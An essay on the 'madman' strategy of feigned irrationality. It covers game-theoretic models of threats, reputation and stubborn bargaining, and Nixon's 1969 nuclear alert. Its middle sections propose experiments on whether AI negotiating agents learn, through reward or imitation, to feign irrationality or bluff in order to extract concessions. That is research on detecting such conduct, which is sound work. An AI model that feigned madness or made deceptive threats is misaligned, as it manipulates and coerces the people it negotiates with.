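# Feigned irrationality in AI negotiators and strategic advisers

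## What feigned irrationality is and how it could make a threat believable

Feigned irrationality means pretending to disregard one's own losses or interests in order to gain from how others respond. *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) traces the idea to Machiavelli, who wrote in 1517 that "at times it is a very wise thing to simulate madness". His example was Junius Brutus, who threatened no one but played the fool under Rome's last king so that nobody would think him dangerous. Feigned madness as a support for threats became a subject of study in the late 1950s, when American strategists were asking how a government could believably threaten a nuclear war that would ruin its own country too. Richard Nixon later called his version the "Madman Theory". The *madman strategy* is the use of feigned irrationality to make a threat believable when carrying it out would also hurt the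 one who made it.

The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence. Researchers make language models haggle over prices and play national leaders in simulated crises, and human decision-makers can ask such models for advice. Whether these systems feign irrationality, and whether they would gain from it, depends first on why the tactic should work.

### A threat that hurts both sides

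A threat is a response rule of the form "if you do this, I will do that." The threatened action harms the player who makes the threat as well as the player who receives it (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023). Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the text of a lecture from March 1959, models a threat as a small game in which the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can then punish or accept the result. Once the victim has resisted, punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off than accepting, so a victim who can work this out has little reason to comply.

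Strategists often use the game of chicken to illustrate the problem. Bertrand Russell, in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, compared the nuclear policy of East and West to this game, in which two drivers speed toward each other along a white line and the first to swerve loses face. The table below shows one possible set of payoffs, with driver A's first in each cell.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
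|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose A announces, "I am going straight whatever you do." If B goes straight, A loses 1 by swerving or 10 by crashing, so a sane A swerves. B knows this and ignores the announcement.

But B does not need to be sure that A will go straight. Let *p* be the probability that B assigns to it, which is the *credibility* of A's threat. B's expected payoff is −*p* from swerving and (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−10), or 1 − 11*p*, from going straight. Swerving is therefore better whenever *p* is above 0.1. If the payoff from a crash were −100 instead of −10, the threshold would fall to 0.01. A worse disaster reduces the credibility the threat needs, but it also makes it harder to believe that anyone would choose to go straight. A still has to give B a reason to assign even a one per cent chance to it.

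### Three ways to make the threat credible

One way to make a threat credible is a *commitment tactic*, in which a party visibly removes or penalises its own option to back down. In the game of chicken, the standard example is a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) gives a more everyday example. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. With the forfeit, any price above $16,000 would cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

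The buyer in this story is sane and tells no lies. He changes his own incentives and shows the seller the change. Schelling also listed ways this can fail. The commitment is useless if the seller cannot see it, and the seller may commit to $19,000 first or pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. The failure is worse with cars. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, a driver who throws out the steering wheel will crash if the other driver turns out to be crazy.

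Brinkmanship means raising a shared risk of disaster rather than threatening certain disaster. Schelling illustrates it with two people in a rowing boat. The threat "Row, or I'll tip us both over" is hard to believe. Rocking the boat is easier to believe, because the boat may tip over whether or not the person rocking it wants it to. Schelling's main point is that the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control.

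With the payoffs above, suppose A can start something that has a 20 per cent chance of causing a crash unless B swerves at once, and suppose A will swerve if the danger passes. If B holds out, B expects 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 1 = −1.2, slightly worse than the −1 from swerving, and A expects −2.8. A's expected loss is much smaller than the −10 from a certain crash, so A is more likely to start the process. But it is still worse than giving in at the outset, and if A can stop the process at any moment, B may wait for A to do so. Schelling conceded this and called the result a war of nerves. The risks in real cases have not always been small. Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and even.

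In the madman strategy, A keeps the steering wheel and tries to change what B believes about A's payoffs. Suppose a crash is worth 0 to a driver instead of −10. That driver does better by going straight whether B swerves (+1 instead of 0) or goes straight (0 instead of −1), so B will swerve if B believes A is such a driver. A does not have to be one, as long as B thinks there is at least a one-in-ten chance of it.

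Brinkmanship and the madman strategy are easily confused because both involve frightening behaviour near an edge. In a passage reprinted by the History News Network, the writer Jonathan Schell distinguished them by what the enemy fears. In brinkmanship the enemy fears that you might slip over the edge, whereas a reputation for irrationality makes the enemy fear that you might go over on purpose.

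### What the strategists claimed for madness

In his lecture, Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat plausible: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up forfeits, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing to be irrational. He added that one could also actually be irrational, like Hitler. In another lecture that month, "The Political Uses of Madness", he argued that when war is very costly, a blackmailer does better if he is "convincingly mad". According to McManus, Ellsberg told her that he meant this as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave. He wrote in his memoirs that he never thought the approach remotely advisable, though people sometimes read his argument as advice to presidents.

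Schelling denied that people fall on a single scale from rational to irrational. A person or a government may have inconsistent values, calculate badly, fail to receive messages, or act at random, and each of these failings changes what an opponent can achieve by threats. Some of the failings are useful, which is why he wrote that "it may be perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational". In one of his examples, a man who knocks at the door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Threats are also less likely to work on someone who cannot hear or understand them.

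Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist who co-founded the Hudson Institute, used the phrase "rationality of irrationality" for tactics in which irrational conduct, or the expectation of it, brings a rational advantage. In the extracts that John Wohlstetter collected in *Herman Kahn* (2010), Kahn grants that a reckless leader who is crazy, or who "realistically simulates madness", would have an important negotiating edge. But he thought the United States could not use this tactic, because looking insane was not an option for a democracy in an alliance of democracies, though it might be for a totalitarian state.

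Kahn's second worry was that a force that looks trigger-happy gives the enemy a reason to strike first. This worry doesn't seem to depend on any view about democracy. Chicken leaves out this risk because B can only swerve or go straight. A real opponent who becomes convinced that A is mad might shoot out A's tyres instead.

### Real or feigned, erratic or fanatical

McManus argues that opponents respond to what they believe about a leader, so a successful pretence of madness should at first work exactly as well as real madness. If the target resists, however, a driver who truly does not mind a crash will crash, while a pretender, who has the ordinary payoffs from the table, will swerve at the last moment if he can. Feigned madness is also harder to make believable. Schelling observed that true things are easier to demonstrate than false ones, and that a sophisticated negotiator may struggle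 to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. A commitment tactic avoids this difficulty because it makes the negotiator's claim true.

The word "mad" also covers two different expectations, which Ellsberg distinguished. One is that a blackmailer is unpredictable, "at least 1% likely to do anything". The other is that the blackmailer consistently, and even predictably, pursues abnormal goals, like a fanatic who counts the costs of war as nothing. Either can lead the target to see a small chance that the threat will be carried out, which is what the threat needs to work. I think the two differ in what happens after the target gives in.

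Schelling noted that a threat of destruction deters only if it comes with an implied promise not to destroy an enemy who complies. The target's belief that yielding will end the punishment and the demands is called *assurance*. It can be put into the sum. Let *H* be the harm from punishment, *d* the cost of meeting the demand, *p* the chance of punishment after resisting and *r* the chance of punishment after yielding. Resisting costs *pH* on average, and yielding costs *d* + *rH*. The target should yield only if

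(*p* − *r*) × *H* > *d*.

Suppose *H* = 100, *d* = 1 and *p* = 0.03. If yielding brings safety, so that *r* = 0, the left side is 3 and the target should yield. If the threatener is so erratic that *r* = 0.025, the left side falls to 0.5 and the target should resist, even though the threat is just as credible. An erratic threatener might attack even a target that has yielded. This problem is smaller for a fanatic with one fixed demand.

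McManus reaches a compatible conclusion using finer categories. She distinguishes leaders who seem to pursue extreme preferences rationally from those who seem not to weigh consequences at all. She also distinguishes perceived madness that is limited to certain issues from madness that extends to everything. She argues that the most helpful kind is an extreme preference confined to the issue under negotiation, and that the other kinds help less and may do harm.

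### What would count as an AI learning to feign

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of human writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. They can then train it further by reward. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the result, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a bargaining task, the score might be the profit on a deal, and the other bargainer might be a copy of the same model, which is called *self-play*. People can also change a model's behaviour without training by giving it a *persona prompt*, an instruction to adopt a particular character or manner. A model is an agent if it can make offers or choose moves as well as write about them.

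Suppose a seller's agent has to divide $100 with a buyer and declares that it would rather both sides get nothing than accept less than $80. This might be feigned irrationality, but it might also be a bug or an order from the seller. We would want evidence of four things before saying that the agent has *learned to feign* irrationality.

1. The behaviour appears. The agent talks or acts as if its own losses did not matter. Turning down a poor offer is not enough, because the agent may have a good *outside option*, meaning what it gets if no deal is made.
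2. The behaviour is not in the instructions. Nobody told the agent to be furious, desperate or unreasonable.
3. The behaviour serves the agent's aim. Against the same buyers, the agent earns more with the outbursts than without them.
4. The agent acts differently when nobody can be impressed. Give it a final offer of $20 that the buyer cannot change, with no later rounds and no one to hear about the result. An agent that truly does not care about money may still refuse. One that was pretending should take the $20.

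None of this requires a view on whether a language model has intentions, but it does require experiments that vary the audience, and the results will sometimes be hard to interpret. An agent trained only with buyers who could react has had no chance to learn when to stop acting irrationally, so it might refuse the $20 out of something like habit even when no buyer could react. A bluffer would be expected to show a *signal-action gap*, a difference between what a player announces and what it then does, but so will a model that loses track of its earlier statements. The gap is better evidence of feigning if it appears and disappears depending on the audience.

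Such behaviour has three obvious possible sources. One is instruction, where a person chooses the tactic and the model only acts it out. The act may still work on the buyer, but the agent has not learned to feign in the sense above, and the outbursts should stop when the experimenter deletes the persona prompt.

Reward could produce feigned irrationality even if no one asks for it. If buyers in training concede when the model has an outburst, the scoring rule will favour outbursts. They should then become more common as training goes on, and fade if the experimenter switches to buyers who never concede.

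A model can feign irrationality by imitating its training data, without being instructed to or rewarded for it. That data includes Cold War histories, novels about unstable kings, a great deal of advice on haggling and, very probably, discussions of Schelling and Nixon. A model asked to play a cornered head of state may produce a madman's threat because such texts tend to continue that way. If the behaviour comes from imitation, it should appear before any training by reward, and it may appear even where it loses money.

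The origins can also combine. A model may first produce an outburst through imitation, then keep producing outbursts because they are rewarded. It would then be hard to tell the two origins apart by testing only the finished model. An experimenter would need copies of the model saved before and during its training by reward.

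## When a rational bargainer gains by imitating an irrational one

With the payoffs used above, a driver in the game of chicken wins if the other driver thinks there is at least a one-in-ten chance that he does not mind crashing. Few people would have that much doubt about a stranger. In 1982, economists showed how a player can make a much smaller doubt grow by behaving as an irrational player would. Later work on bargaining and war shows when this strategy helps the player who uses it and how it harms both sides.

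### How a small doubt grows

The economist Reinhard Selten had posed the problem as a story about a chain store. The store has branches in many towns, and in one town after another a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. Suppose that if the rival stays out of a town, the store earns 2 there and the rival earns 0. If the rival opens and the store shares the market, the store earns 0 and the rival earns 0.5. If the store starts a price war instead, it loses 1 and the rival loses 0.5.

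Selten noticed that the common-sense plan of fighting the first few rivals to scare off the rest does not work. In the last town, the store has nobody left to scare, so it will share the market. The rival in the second-last town knows that a fight there cannot change what happens in the last one, so it opens too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) changes one assumption, so that rivals see a small chance that the store enjoys price wars. An ordinary store now has a reputation to protect, because sharing a single market would prove that it is ordinary. With the payoffs above, a rival opens only if it puts the chance of a fight at one half or less. If the store then fights, the rivals' estimate of the chance that it enjoys price wars at least doubles, because a store that enjoys them was certain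 to fight and the overall chance of a fight was no more than half. Starting from one in a thousand, ten doublings would take the estimate past 100 per cent, so at most ten rivals can ever think it worth opening. In a chain of 100 towns, roughly the first 90 rivals stay out without a fight.

The store's *reputation* is the probability that others assign, given its past behaviour, to its being an irrational or stubborn type. This is the probability that doubles in the story. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result with rivals who suspect that the store may follow a simple rule, such as always fighting. They pointed out that without some such suspicion, even a long run of price wars should not change a rival's forecast of what the store will do next. They also found that a reputation is worth more when its owner has more chances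 to use it.

The tactic needs very little doubt to work. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that it can succeed even if every rival knows the store dislikes price wars, as long as each is unsure whether the others know.

In Selten's story, only the store has a reputation to build. Kreps and Wilson also considered a single rival who meets the store repeatedly and might be the sort that opens shops even when a price war is certain. Both sides then gain by looking irrational, and they fight round after round until one gives in. Bargaining is often like this, because either party may claim it will never concede.

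### Bargaining with someone who may be stubborn

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) worked out what happens when two people divide a sum of money, set to 1, and each might be a *stubborn type*, a player who accepts any offer that meets a fixed demand and refuses all others. Player *i* demands a share *a<sub>i</sub>* and player *j* demands *a<sub>j</sub>*, and the two demands add up to more than 1. Each player is stubborn with a small probability *z*, which may differ between the players, and neither can tell which type the other is. A rational player cares only about how much money they get and when. If the discount rate is *r* per day, a payoff of *x* after *t* days is worth *x*e<sup>−*rt*</sup> today.

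Abreu and Gul show that compromising, say by coming down from 0.6 to 0.55, does not help a rational player if the players can make offers frequently. Anyone who lowers a demand reveals that she is rational, while her opponent may still be stubborn. A rational opponent then has every reason to keep pretending to be stubborn, and the player who lowered her demand gives in almost immediately. A rational player therefore has two real options, to hold out or to accept the other side's terms, and bargaining becomes a war of attrition.

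The next step is to find how fast each player gives in. Suppose *j* is deciding whether to concede now or a moment later. Conceding now yields 1 − *a<sub>i</sub>*, so waiting costs *r*(1 − *a<sub>i</sub>*) per day in lost interest. But *i* might concede first, in which case *j* gets *a<sub>j</sub>* instead of 1 − *a<sub>i</sub>*, a gain of *a<sub>i</sub>* + *a<sub>j</sub>* − 1. If *i* conceded quickly enough to make waiting clearly worthwhile, *j* would never concede. If *i* conceded too slowly, *j* would give up at once. In equilibrium the cost and the expected gain balance, which means that *i* concedes at the rate

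λ<sub>i</sub> = *r*(1 − *a<sub>i</sub>*) / (*a<sub>i</sub>* + *a<sub>j</sub>* − 1).

Only rational players ever concede, so every day that *i* holds out makes it likelier that *i* is stubborn. Starting from *z<sub>i</sub>*, the reputation of *i* grows to *z<sub>i</sub>*e<sup>λ<sub>i</sub>*t*</sup> after *t* days. It reaches certainty at time

*T<sub>i</sub>* = −ln(*z<sub>i</sub>*) / λ<sub>i</sub>.

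Both players' reputations must reach certainty on the same day. If *i*'s reputation got there first, a rational *j* would have no hope left at that moment and would surrender. But *i*, expecting this surrender, would stop conceding shortly beforehand to benefit from it, and the steady rate of concession would break down. The players can avoid this only if the one whose reputation would take longer to reach certainty concedes at the very start with some probability. If that player does not concede then, his or her reputation rises to the level needed for both to reach certainty together.

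For example, suppose a buyer and a seller each demand 0.6, and the discount rate is 0.1 per day. The seller has a 10 per cent chance of being stubborn and the buyer a 1 per cent chance.

1. Each concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.2 per day.
2. With no concession at the start, the seller's reputation would reach certainty after about 11.5 days and the buyer's after about 23.
3. The buyer's reputation therefore has to jump from 1 to 10 per cent at the outset. If the buyer concedes at once with probability *q*, the reputation of a buyer who holds out is 0.01 / (1 − *q*). This equals 0.1 when *q* = 0.9.
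4. A rational seller expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The second term uses 0.4 because, once the waiting begins, holding out is worth no more to the seller than conceding. A rational buyer expects 0.40.

So out of 100 buyers, 90 give in immediately, 1 is stubborn and 9 are rational buyers imitating the stubborn one. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's *Reputational Spillovers* (2026) gives a shortcut for players with equal demands and equal patience, in which the less feared player *j* concedes immediately with probability 1 − *z<sub>j</sub>*/*z<sub>i</sub>*. This is also 0.9 here.

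The table below applies the same calculation to other reputations. The payoffs are those of rational players.

| Seller's reputation | Buyer's reputation | Immediate concession | Seller expects | Buyer expects | Lost to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | none | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 1% | buyer, 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 10% | none | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 20% | seller, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

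How well each player does depends on the ratio between the two reputations. Two players with a 10 per cent reputation do no better than two with 1 per cent, and both pairs do worse than if they had split the money evenly on the first day. In the 10 per cent case, half of the disputes last longer than about 1.7 days, and one in a hundred never ends, because both players really are stubborn. Nearly all of the lost 0.2 comes from waiting.

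In the table, when the seller's reputation rises from 1 to 10 per cent, the seller gains 0.18 and the buyer loses nothing, because the buyer was already getting only what immediate surrender would bring. If the buyer's reputation then rises to match, the seller loses the 0.18 and the buyer is no better off. The buyer gains only by overtaking the seller, which gives the seller the same reason to move ahead again.

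In this model, a player can gain strength by seeming more stubborn or by being more patient. A player who is vastly more patient than a rational opponent gets nearly everything he demands. A large demand weakens a player, because it lowers his own rate of concession and so his reputation for stubbornness takes longer to build. Patience matters for tests on AI because a program that loses almost nothing from another round of talks might win by waiting, without anyone thinking it irrational.

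Abreu and Gul also let rational players choose among several demands that a stubborn type might make, rather than the single demand assumed so far. The imitation is more convincing when fewer rational players choose the same demand. Suppose 1 per cent of sellers are stubborn at 0.6. If every rational seller also demands 0.6, the seller's reputation stays at 1 per cent. If only one rational seller in ten demands 0.6, a seller who does so has a reputation of about 9 per cent.

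Abreu and Gul found that, with a wide enough range of demands, the waste disappears as the chance of stubbornness goes to zero. Rational players then choose demands that are almost compatible and divide the money according to their patience. The waste remains in the example above because its players are exactly alike and have only one demand to imitate. The loss of 0.2 therefore shows what can happen between closely matched opponents with rigid demands, and is not a general estimate of the loss from feigned stubbornness.

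People seem to play something like this game. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in a laboratory with stubborn types built in, and their subjects imitated those types. According to Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, the subjects also made more aggressive demands and fought for longer than the theory predicts.

### Crazy types and the risk of war

A stubborn buyer can only delay a sale, but in *War with Crazy Types*, Acharya and Grillo (2015) studied a setting in which imitating an irrational player means attacking someone. In their introductory example, Country A can attack Country B or leave it in peace. If A attacks, B can surrender or retaliate. If B retaliates, A chooses between an armistice and total war. The payoffs below are for a case in which A is militarily stronger.

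| Outcome | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 2 | 3 |
| A attacks, B surrenders | 3 | 1 |
| A attacks, B retaliates, armistice | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| A attacks, B retaliates, total war | 0 | 0 |

If both countries know that A is rational, A does not attack, because B would retaliate, knowing that A would then prefer an armistice to total war. A would end up with 1.9 instead of 2.

Suppose B thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that A's leader is a crazy type who always attacks and always chooses total war. If rational leaders never attacked, B would take an attack as proof of craziness and surrender, so a rational leader would want to attack. If rational leaders always attacked, B would learn nothing from an attack and would retaliate, so a rational leader would regret attacking. In equilibrium, the rational leader attacks just often enough to leave B undecided between surrendering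 and retaliating.

B gets 1 from surrendering. Retaliating gives B 1.1 if the attacker is rational and 0 if the attacker is crazy. The two choices have the same expected payoff when the attacker has about a 9 per cent chance of being crazy, which happens if rational leaders attack about 10 per cent of the time. B retaliates against about 91 per cent of attacks, so the chance of war is about 10 per cent, ten times the chance that A's leader is crazy. About nine in ten of these wars are between two rational countries.

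Rational leaders gain nothing on average by feigning irrationality, because B retaliates so often that A's expected payoff from an attack is exactly 2, the same as from peace. B's expected payoff falls from 3 to 2.78. A would gain if it could bind itself to feign less often, because B would then be more likely to believe that an attack was truly irrational. But B would not believe such a promise, since A would want to break it.

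The tenfold increase in risk depends on the payoffs. In this example, the chance of war is the chance that A is crazy divided by (*w* − 1), where *w* is what B gets from an armistice. With *w* = 1.1, a 1 per cent chance that A is crazy creates a 10 per cent risk of war. If B were stronger and *w* were 2, the risk would be only 1 per cent.

If B already sees a larger chance, 10 per cent, that A is crazy, B surrenders even though every rational leader in A's position would attack. A gets 3 without a war. Just below the threshold for surrender, at about 9 per cent, war is roughly 90 per cent likely, so in this small game a leader with a moderate reputation for craziness is likely to get war and no concessions.

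In the full version of the model, either country may be crazy, and B can make A an offer before the fighting spreads. Acharya and Grillo describe two opposing motives. The *reputation motive* is the wish to look crazy to get a better settlement. It also limits how often a rational leader can feign craziness, because frequent imitation would make aggression unconvincing. The *defence motive* is the target's wish to make feigning unprofitable by conceding less often.

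When countries A and B are both very probably rational, both sometimes pretend to be crazy, and A gains nothing on average from doing so. If A is likely enough to be crazy and B is very probably rational, a rational A always pretends, and benefits from it. If B might well be crazy too, a rational A never pretends. In one set of payoffs that Acharya and Grillo use, peace is worth 0.55 to A, a concession from a rational B is worth 0.555, and the offer a crazy B would make is worth 0.45. Attacking can gain A at most 0.005 and may lose it 0.10, so a rational A should stay at peace once the chance that B is crazy exceeds about 5 per cent.

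A's prospects are worse than those of the chain store, which could make up for an early fight's losses in its dealings with a long line of later rivals. A has only one crisis in which to recover its losses, and B fights back often enough to prevent that.

### Four predictions for AI agents

These economists and political scientists were thinking of firms, bargainers and governments, but their reasoning applies to any player that responds to gains and losses. It leads to four predictions that an experimenter can test on AI agents by changing the counterpart or the setting.

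Feigned irrationality should help only against a counterpart that updates its beliefs. The seller in the example earns 0.58 because the buyer treats the seller as more likely to be stubborn and understands where further waiting leads. Language models may not reason this way. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated supply-chain bargaining, the agents recognised the structure of the problem but fell back on rules of thumb. Sellers who made the opening offer proposed 60.5 units on average, almost exactly the 60 one would expect before learning anything about the buyer. Uninformed agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also anchored on their initial beliefs. Buyers with high private demand in the supply-chain study did pose as low-demand buyers in 13.8 per cent of their turns on average, but this is ordinary bluffing about what a deal is worth and does not require anyone to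 look irrational.

A counterpart that does not update its beliefs about the agent might still concede. Some bargainers split the difference whatever the other side does, so an agent can exploit them by making an extreme demand, without having to seem irrational. An experimenter should therefore pair the agent with one scripted opponent that updates its beliefs and another that halves the gap every round. If outbursts improve the agent's results as much against the second opponent as against the first, the agent's reputation isn't producing the gain.

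The tactic also needs a lasting identity or record. In the chain-store story, the store fights because later rivals will hear about it. In Abreu and Gul's model, the record can cover a single negotiation, but the buyer must know that the same seller has refused every offer since the first day. An agent that makes one final offer to a stranger, with no earlier or later dealings, cannot build a reputation.

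A reputation does not require a long record. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2022) studies a patient seller whose customers see only how often he took each action in the last few periods. In a broad class of games, the seller can get nearly the full benefit of a reputation even if customers see just one past period. But in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), a patient player's ability to erase its records causes costly delay before it can establish a reputation. Anyone running an AI agent can do something similar by starting a new copy with an empty history, so counterparts might reasonably distrust an agent with a short record.

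A lasting identity can also hurt a bargainer. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser studied a player who bargains with two opponents at once and is stubborn with either both or neither. Giving in to one opponent reveals to the other that she is rational. They found that sharing one reputation across both disputes never makes her better off than negotiating each separately, and makes her worse off when her reputation for stubbornness lies between those of her two opponents. Many copies of one language model may bargain at the same time, and if counterparts know this and share what they learn, a concession by one copy could weaken the bargaining position of all of them. An experimenter could test this by varying whether counterparts know which model they are facing and whether they can see its other negotiations.

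As feigning spreads, each agent should gain less from it. If every rational seller demands 0.6, the demand is no longer evidence that a seller is irrational. Opponents may also build reputations of their own, which can eliminate a gain of 0.18 and bring back the delay. Kreps and Wilson likewise concluded that the power of a reputation depends on whether one's opponents are also seeking one. Rivals who each face a long-lived store only once, for example, have little reason to resist it.

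This matters for agents trained by self-play, because their opponents soon acquire each improvement in the tactic too. An experimenter could mix feigning and ordinary agents in different proportions and measure what each kind earns. A lone feigner should do well, but if every agent feigns, deals should come later or fail more often, and the average agent should earn less than if none did.

Finally, the tactic should fail if the other side has no assurance that yielding will end the matter. Abreu and Gul provide this assurance by assuming that the stubborn type takes 0.6 and asks for nothing more. Acharya and Grillo also assume that a crazy leader accepts any offer that meets his demand, and they acknowledge that this rules out crazy types who "keep coming back to demand more each time they are appeased".

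Suppose we change the paper's introductory example so that a crazy A attacks again after B surrenders and takes the 1 that B had kept. Against a crazy A, B now gets 0 whether it surrenders or retaliates. Against a rational A, B gets 1 from surrendering and 1.1 from retaliating. B should therefore retaliate unless it is certain that A is crazy. A more frightening reputation no longer helps A, and a rational A who expects retaliation should keep the peace.

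An AI agent that plays a furious character in every message, even after its counterpart has agreed, may undermine its own threats by making the counterpart doubt that yielding will settle the matter. An experiment could test this by keeping the threat the same and varying whether the counterpart sees that the agent has kept its past deals or reopened them. If the agent wins as many concessions with a history of reopening deals as with a history of keeping them, the prediction is wrong, at least for that counterpart. Software that the counterpart can inspect might provide the same assurance as a history of kept deals.

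## Leaders who tried to look mad: Nixon's 1969 nuclear alert and the record since

The best-documented attempt at the madman strategy took place in 1969, Richard Nixon's first year as US president. Declassified papers show in some detail what the White House wanted and what it did to look dangerous, but much less about how Moscow and Hanoi interpreted it. Other leaders have tried to look mad, or have looked mad without trying, and political scientists have studied their cases to learn whether the reputation helps.

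### Nixon's aim and the Korean precedent

When Nixon took office, American troops were fighting in Vietnam to keep the South's government from falling to the communist North. The historians Burr and Kimball (2015) describe his goal as a withdrawal of both American and North Vietnamese troops from the South that would give the South's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, a decent chance of surviving for two to five years. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, did not expect to achieve this on the battlefield and hoped the Soviet Union would put pressure on Hanoi. In *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*, Burr and Kimball (2002) cite a February 1969 conversation in which Nixon told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that the Soviets supplied 85 per cent of North Vietnam's weapons.

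The name "Madman Theory" comes from a 1978 memoir by H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff. Haldeman recalled Nixon saying that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to stop the war. His aides would "slip the word" that Nixon was obsessed with communism, had his hand on the nuclear button, and that "we can't restrain him when he is angry". Nixon predicted that North Vietnam's leader, Ho Chi Minh, would then be in Paris within two days, begging for peace. This is one man's memory, published years later, but a document from 1972 supports it. It records Kissinger telling a Defense Department official that the president's strategy was to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think "we might be 'crazy'".

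Ellsberg did not believe that Nixon got the idea from him, and Burr and Kimball trace it to the Korean War. Nixon was vice president when that war ended in 1953, and Republicans came to believe that President Eisenhower had ended it with a nuclear threat to China. Eisenhower said so himself in 1965, and said that he had sent the warning through India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. State Department officials then searched the files and found no documents supporting so specific a claim. The notes of Eisenhower's secretary of state record only a remark to Nehru that the United States would probably make a "stronger, rather than lesser, military exertion" if the talks failed. Burr and Kimball think that other considerations mattered far more to Mao Zedong, so Nixon may have been copying a threat that did not end the war.

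### From feints to a nuclear alert

The first threats of 1969 were feints. In February, military planners listed real or pretended operations that might frighten Hanoi. The boldest was to send experts in chemical, biological and radiological weapons to the Far East while diplomats hinted at a "technical escalation" of the war. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, passed the list on but wrote that he was more impressed by its disadvantages than by its chances of success. In April the Navy planned a minelaying exercise to make Hanoi expect a blockade of Haiphong, its main port. According to documents posted by the National Security Archive (2023), the purpose was to create a "state of indecision" among North Vietnam's leaders. The exercise did not intimidate them, but two US Senate investigators learned that the Navy had shipped 1,000 mines to the Philippines and wanted to know why.

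In July, Nixon asked Jean Sainteny, a French intermediary, to tell Hanoi that without a solution by 1 November he would resort to "measures of great consequence and force". He had in mind an attack that planners called Duck Hook. It began as a plan to mine Haiphong and grew to include bombing cities and industry. A planning paper from mid-September listed nuclear strikes on three mountain passes into Laos and on the railway lines to China.

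Nixon called off Duck Hook in October. Opponents of the war were planning huge demonstrations for 15 October and mid-November, and he feared a "massive adverse reaction" if the bombing began between them. Laird had also warned him that the United States might lose more than 100 aircraft in five days under the military's version of the attack, without a decisive result. With his ultimatum about to expire and no attack to back it, Nixon instead ordered a worldwide nuclear alert, called the Joint Chiefs of Staff Readiness Test.

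The alert ran from 13 to 30 October. The Air Force stopped training flights and kept more bombers ready on the ground, some units observed radio silence, the Navy sent as many missile submarines to sea as it could, and American warships shadowed Soviet merchant ships bound for Haiphong. In the final phase, Operation Giant Lance, nuclear-armed bombers took off. The historian Jeremi Suri, in *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam*, describes 18 B-52s leaving on the morning of 27 October and flying for 18 hours, at first toward the Soviet Union's eastern border. The order that Burr and Kimball published, however, directed the bombers to circle over eastern Alaska.

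Commanders had instructions to take actions that were "discernible to the Soviets" but not threatening, and to leave the formal alert level unchanged. This was an odd way to make Nixon look out of control, because a Soviet analyst who detected every movement would have seen a large, disciplined exercise.

### What Moscow noticed

The Soviet navy spotted the American ships in the Gulf of Aden, and Soviet ships in the Red Sea reversed course on 21 October. When the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, asked to see Nixon, Kissinger hoped this was a "big break" on Vietnam. But on 27 October the CIA reported no sign of acute Soviet concern, and no mention of the alert in Soviet or Chinese news media or diplomacy. Burr and Kimball found nothing in the memoirs of Dobrynin or the Soviet foreign minister to suggest that either man knew of the alert. They conclude that it changed neither Moscow's policy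 nor Hanoi's position in the peace talks. The 1 November deadline passed without an attack, and Nixon turned to the slower course of withdrawing American troops while strengthening South Vietnam's army.

Moscow could hardly have understood the alert's message when the officials carrying it out did not know what it was. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote to Laird a week after the alert that its success was hard to measure because "the objectives of the test are unknown". The State Department's *Editorial Note* on a meeting of 20 October lists questions Laird's staff prepared for him, including whether Soviet or North Vietnamese sources were picking up the tests at all and whether the risks were manageable.

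Historians still disagree about why Nixon ordered the alert. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and American intelligence reported that Soviet leaders were considering a strike on China's nuclear facilities. The alert may have been a warning against such a strike. Kissinger wrote obliquely in his memoirs that the United States "raised our profile somewhat" in response to Soviet threats to China, and Nixon told *Time* in 1985 that the Soviets had to know he would not tolerate an attack. State Department historians with full access to the classified record declined to choose between the two explanations.

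The evidence from the time favours the Vietnam explanation. Haldeman's diary for 17 October records Kissinger saying that he had "signal-type activity" under way around the world to jar the Soviets and North Vietnam. The White House also asked the military to show readiness for "any eventuality on or about 1 November", the date of the ultimatum to Hanoi. Most of the support for the China explanation comes from what Nixon and Kissinger said years later, though the intelligence reports are real and Nixon may have had both purposes. If China was the reason, the alert might count as a success, because the Soviets did not strike. Kissinger later wrote that uncertainty about the American reaction was a main reason they held back. But Moscow could have worried about how Nixon would respond to a nuclear attack on China without thinking he was mad.

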